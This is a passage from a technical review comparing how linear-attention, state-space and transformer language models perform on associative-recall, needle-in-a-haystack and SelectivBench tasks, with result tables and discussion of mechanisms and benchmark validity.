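KDA's extraction accuracy more than doubled and came close to that of softmax attention trained the standard way, but its text prediction got somewhat worse. The two changes together also brought all four linear models' loss on distant recall tokens below that of the standard softmax model. But the same training also improved softmax attention, which kept its lead when both were trained that way.

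A simpler change, giving recall tokens five times their normal weight, greatly lowered the loss on those tokens. But it raised KDA's average score on the six tests by only 1.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the extra weight on distant context. So even a measure of recall taken from real text imperfectly predicts performance on tasks that require recall.

### Needles in a haystack

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find a short fact, such as a number, in a long text that otherwise has nothing to do with it. Lindqvist and Orvieto averaged KDA's accuracy over texts of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. In the last column, the model received the correct earlier tokens of the answer at each step, and the score is the share of tokens it got right:

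| Training | Standard prompt | Prompt with the exact words before the answer | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.2% | 53.1% | 91.9% |
| Both changes in the last fifth | 39.3% | 66.8% | 95.9% |
| Both changes throughout | 54.4% | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The model usually predicts the next token of the answer correctly but often fails to generate the whole answer by itself, since a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) doesn't test the ability to generate longer answers because its answers are usually one token long.

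The results were also erratic. In a test of finding a number in natural text, the KDA model with both changes throughout training scored 99% at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. On the same test at 4,000 tokens, with a prompt ending in a colon, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 72% to 4% after the two changes were made in the last fifth of training.

Models with similar capacity on MQAR also scored differently on the test. When the filler text was one repeated sentence, gated linear attention found the number in 10% of 2,000-token texts and in none of the 8,000-token texts, while DeltaNet found it in 100% and 97%. Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute DeltaNet's higher scores to its overwriting the entry for a repeated key, so that the repeated sentence takes up little of its memory.

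### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Two models can also reach similar scores by different methods. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) examined how small models solve associative recall. (Simran Arora, who led the work on the Pile, is a different researcher.) The sequences had 32 key-value pairs and one query, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention reached 100%, Based 99% and Mamba 91%, while H3 and Hyena did much worse.

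To find where a model stores the link between a key and its value, researchers replaced the key in the list with another token, after which the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then inserted one internal vector from a run on the original sequence into the run on the altered one. If this restored the correct answer, the vector had carried the missing information.

In attention and Based, restoring the vector at the value token after the first layer recovered the answer, so that layer had already marked the value with its key, as in the two-step method for MQAR. In Mamba, H3 and Hyena, the answer came back mainly when vectors were restored at the query or the key. The paper concludes that these models retrieve the value directly when the query arrives. Mamba also failed when its short convolution covered only the current token, and improved sharply when the convolution also covered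 the previous one.

They then built a harder task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates the sequence and a key can be several tokens away from its value. With 20 symbols and longer grammar rules, Mamba scored 92% and attention 81% at the largest width. Each model still used the same mechanism as before, so accuracy alone didn't show that they worked differently.

It is less clear whether the difference matters for language. Both attention and Mamba generalized better than most of the other models to combinations of query and answer that were missing from the training data, so neither mechanism was clearly more general. The experiments covered only synthetic tasks, and they examined the vectors that pass between the parts of a model but not Mamba's state, where Koren and colleagues found tables of key-value pairs. The apparent direct retrieval may therefore be a lookup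 in a table that isn't visible in the vector at the value token.

### Replacing MQAR with harder tasks

Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, criticize MQAR as too easy and too artificial. Its key-value pairs follow a regular pattern, and it doesn't test whether a model can separate relevant tokens from distracting ones. They also say that developers of some recent models no longer report results on it.

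Their alternative, SelectivBench, uses sequences from an artificial grammar with hidden states. Each visible symbol can stand for several hidden states, and the model has to work out from the earlier symbols which one is meant, much as a reader uses context to tell the two meanings of "bank" apart. There are four tasks:

1. The model identifies the hidden states in a clean sequence.
2. Random noise separates the symbols, with ten noise items in each gap during testing.
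3. The distractions are ordinary symbols that the grammar doesn't allow at that point, so the model can recognize them only from context.
4. The gaps of noise grow to 100 items, far beyond those in training.

The models had eight layers and, in the comparison below, between 67 and 90 million parameters. The scores are averages of four runs:

| Model | Clean sequence | Noise | Misplaced symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
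| DeltaNet | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Gated linear attention | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Transformer | 86% | 77% | 67% |

The ranking depends on the task. Mamba-2 is best on clean sequences. The transformer is slightly ahead on the other two tasks, but its lead over Mamba-2 on misplaced symbols is smaller than the variation between its own runs. On the longest gaps, the transformer falls almost to chance and Gated DeltaNet does better. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low scores to its inability to clear its memory quickly.

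They say that these patterns match results on large-scale language tasks, but they compare their scores with published findings and trained no language models. The data from Lindqvist and Orvieto allow a rough check. On ordinary tokens, Gated DeltaNet was slightly ahead of gated linear attention, which was slightly ahead of DeltaNet, the same order as in the table. However, the losses differed by only 0.01 to 0.02, whereas DeltaNet scored 25 points below gated linear attention on the benchmark's clean sequences. On recall tokens, DeltaNet was better than gated linear attention, and on MQAR it was among the best. The benchmark therefore agrees with the results on ordinary tokens and MQAR with those on recall tokens, so the two measure different abilities.

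Allen-Zhu also considers associative recall too shallow, because small models can solve it, and proposes five other tasks. One of them, Depo, is a form of k-hop lookup with chains of up to 16 steps. He found that Mamba-2 without its short convolution performed no better than gated linear attention, both on the synthetic tasks and in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text. In this case, the synthetic experiment correctly predicted the component's effect on language models.

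The same study shows how hard such checks are at that size. Changing only the random starting point moved benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the differences between architectures were often 1 to 2 points. Every model was guessing on two-step questions, such as when Y was born if Y has the same birth year as X and X was born in 1970. The real-text training therefore couldn't confirm the transformers' advantage on the synthetic tasks, where they followed chains twice as long as the linear models did.
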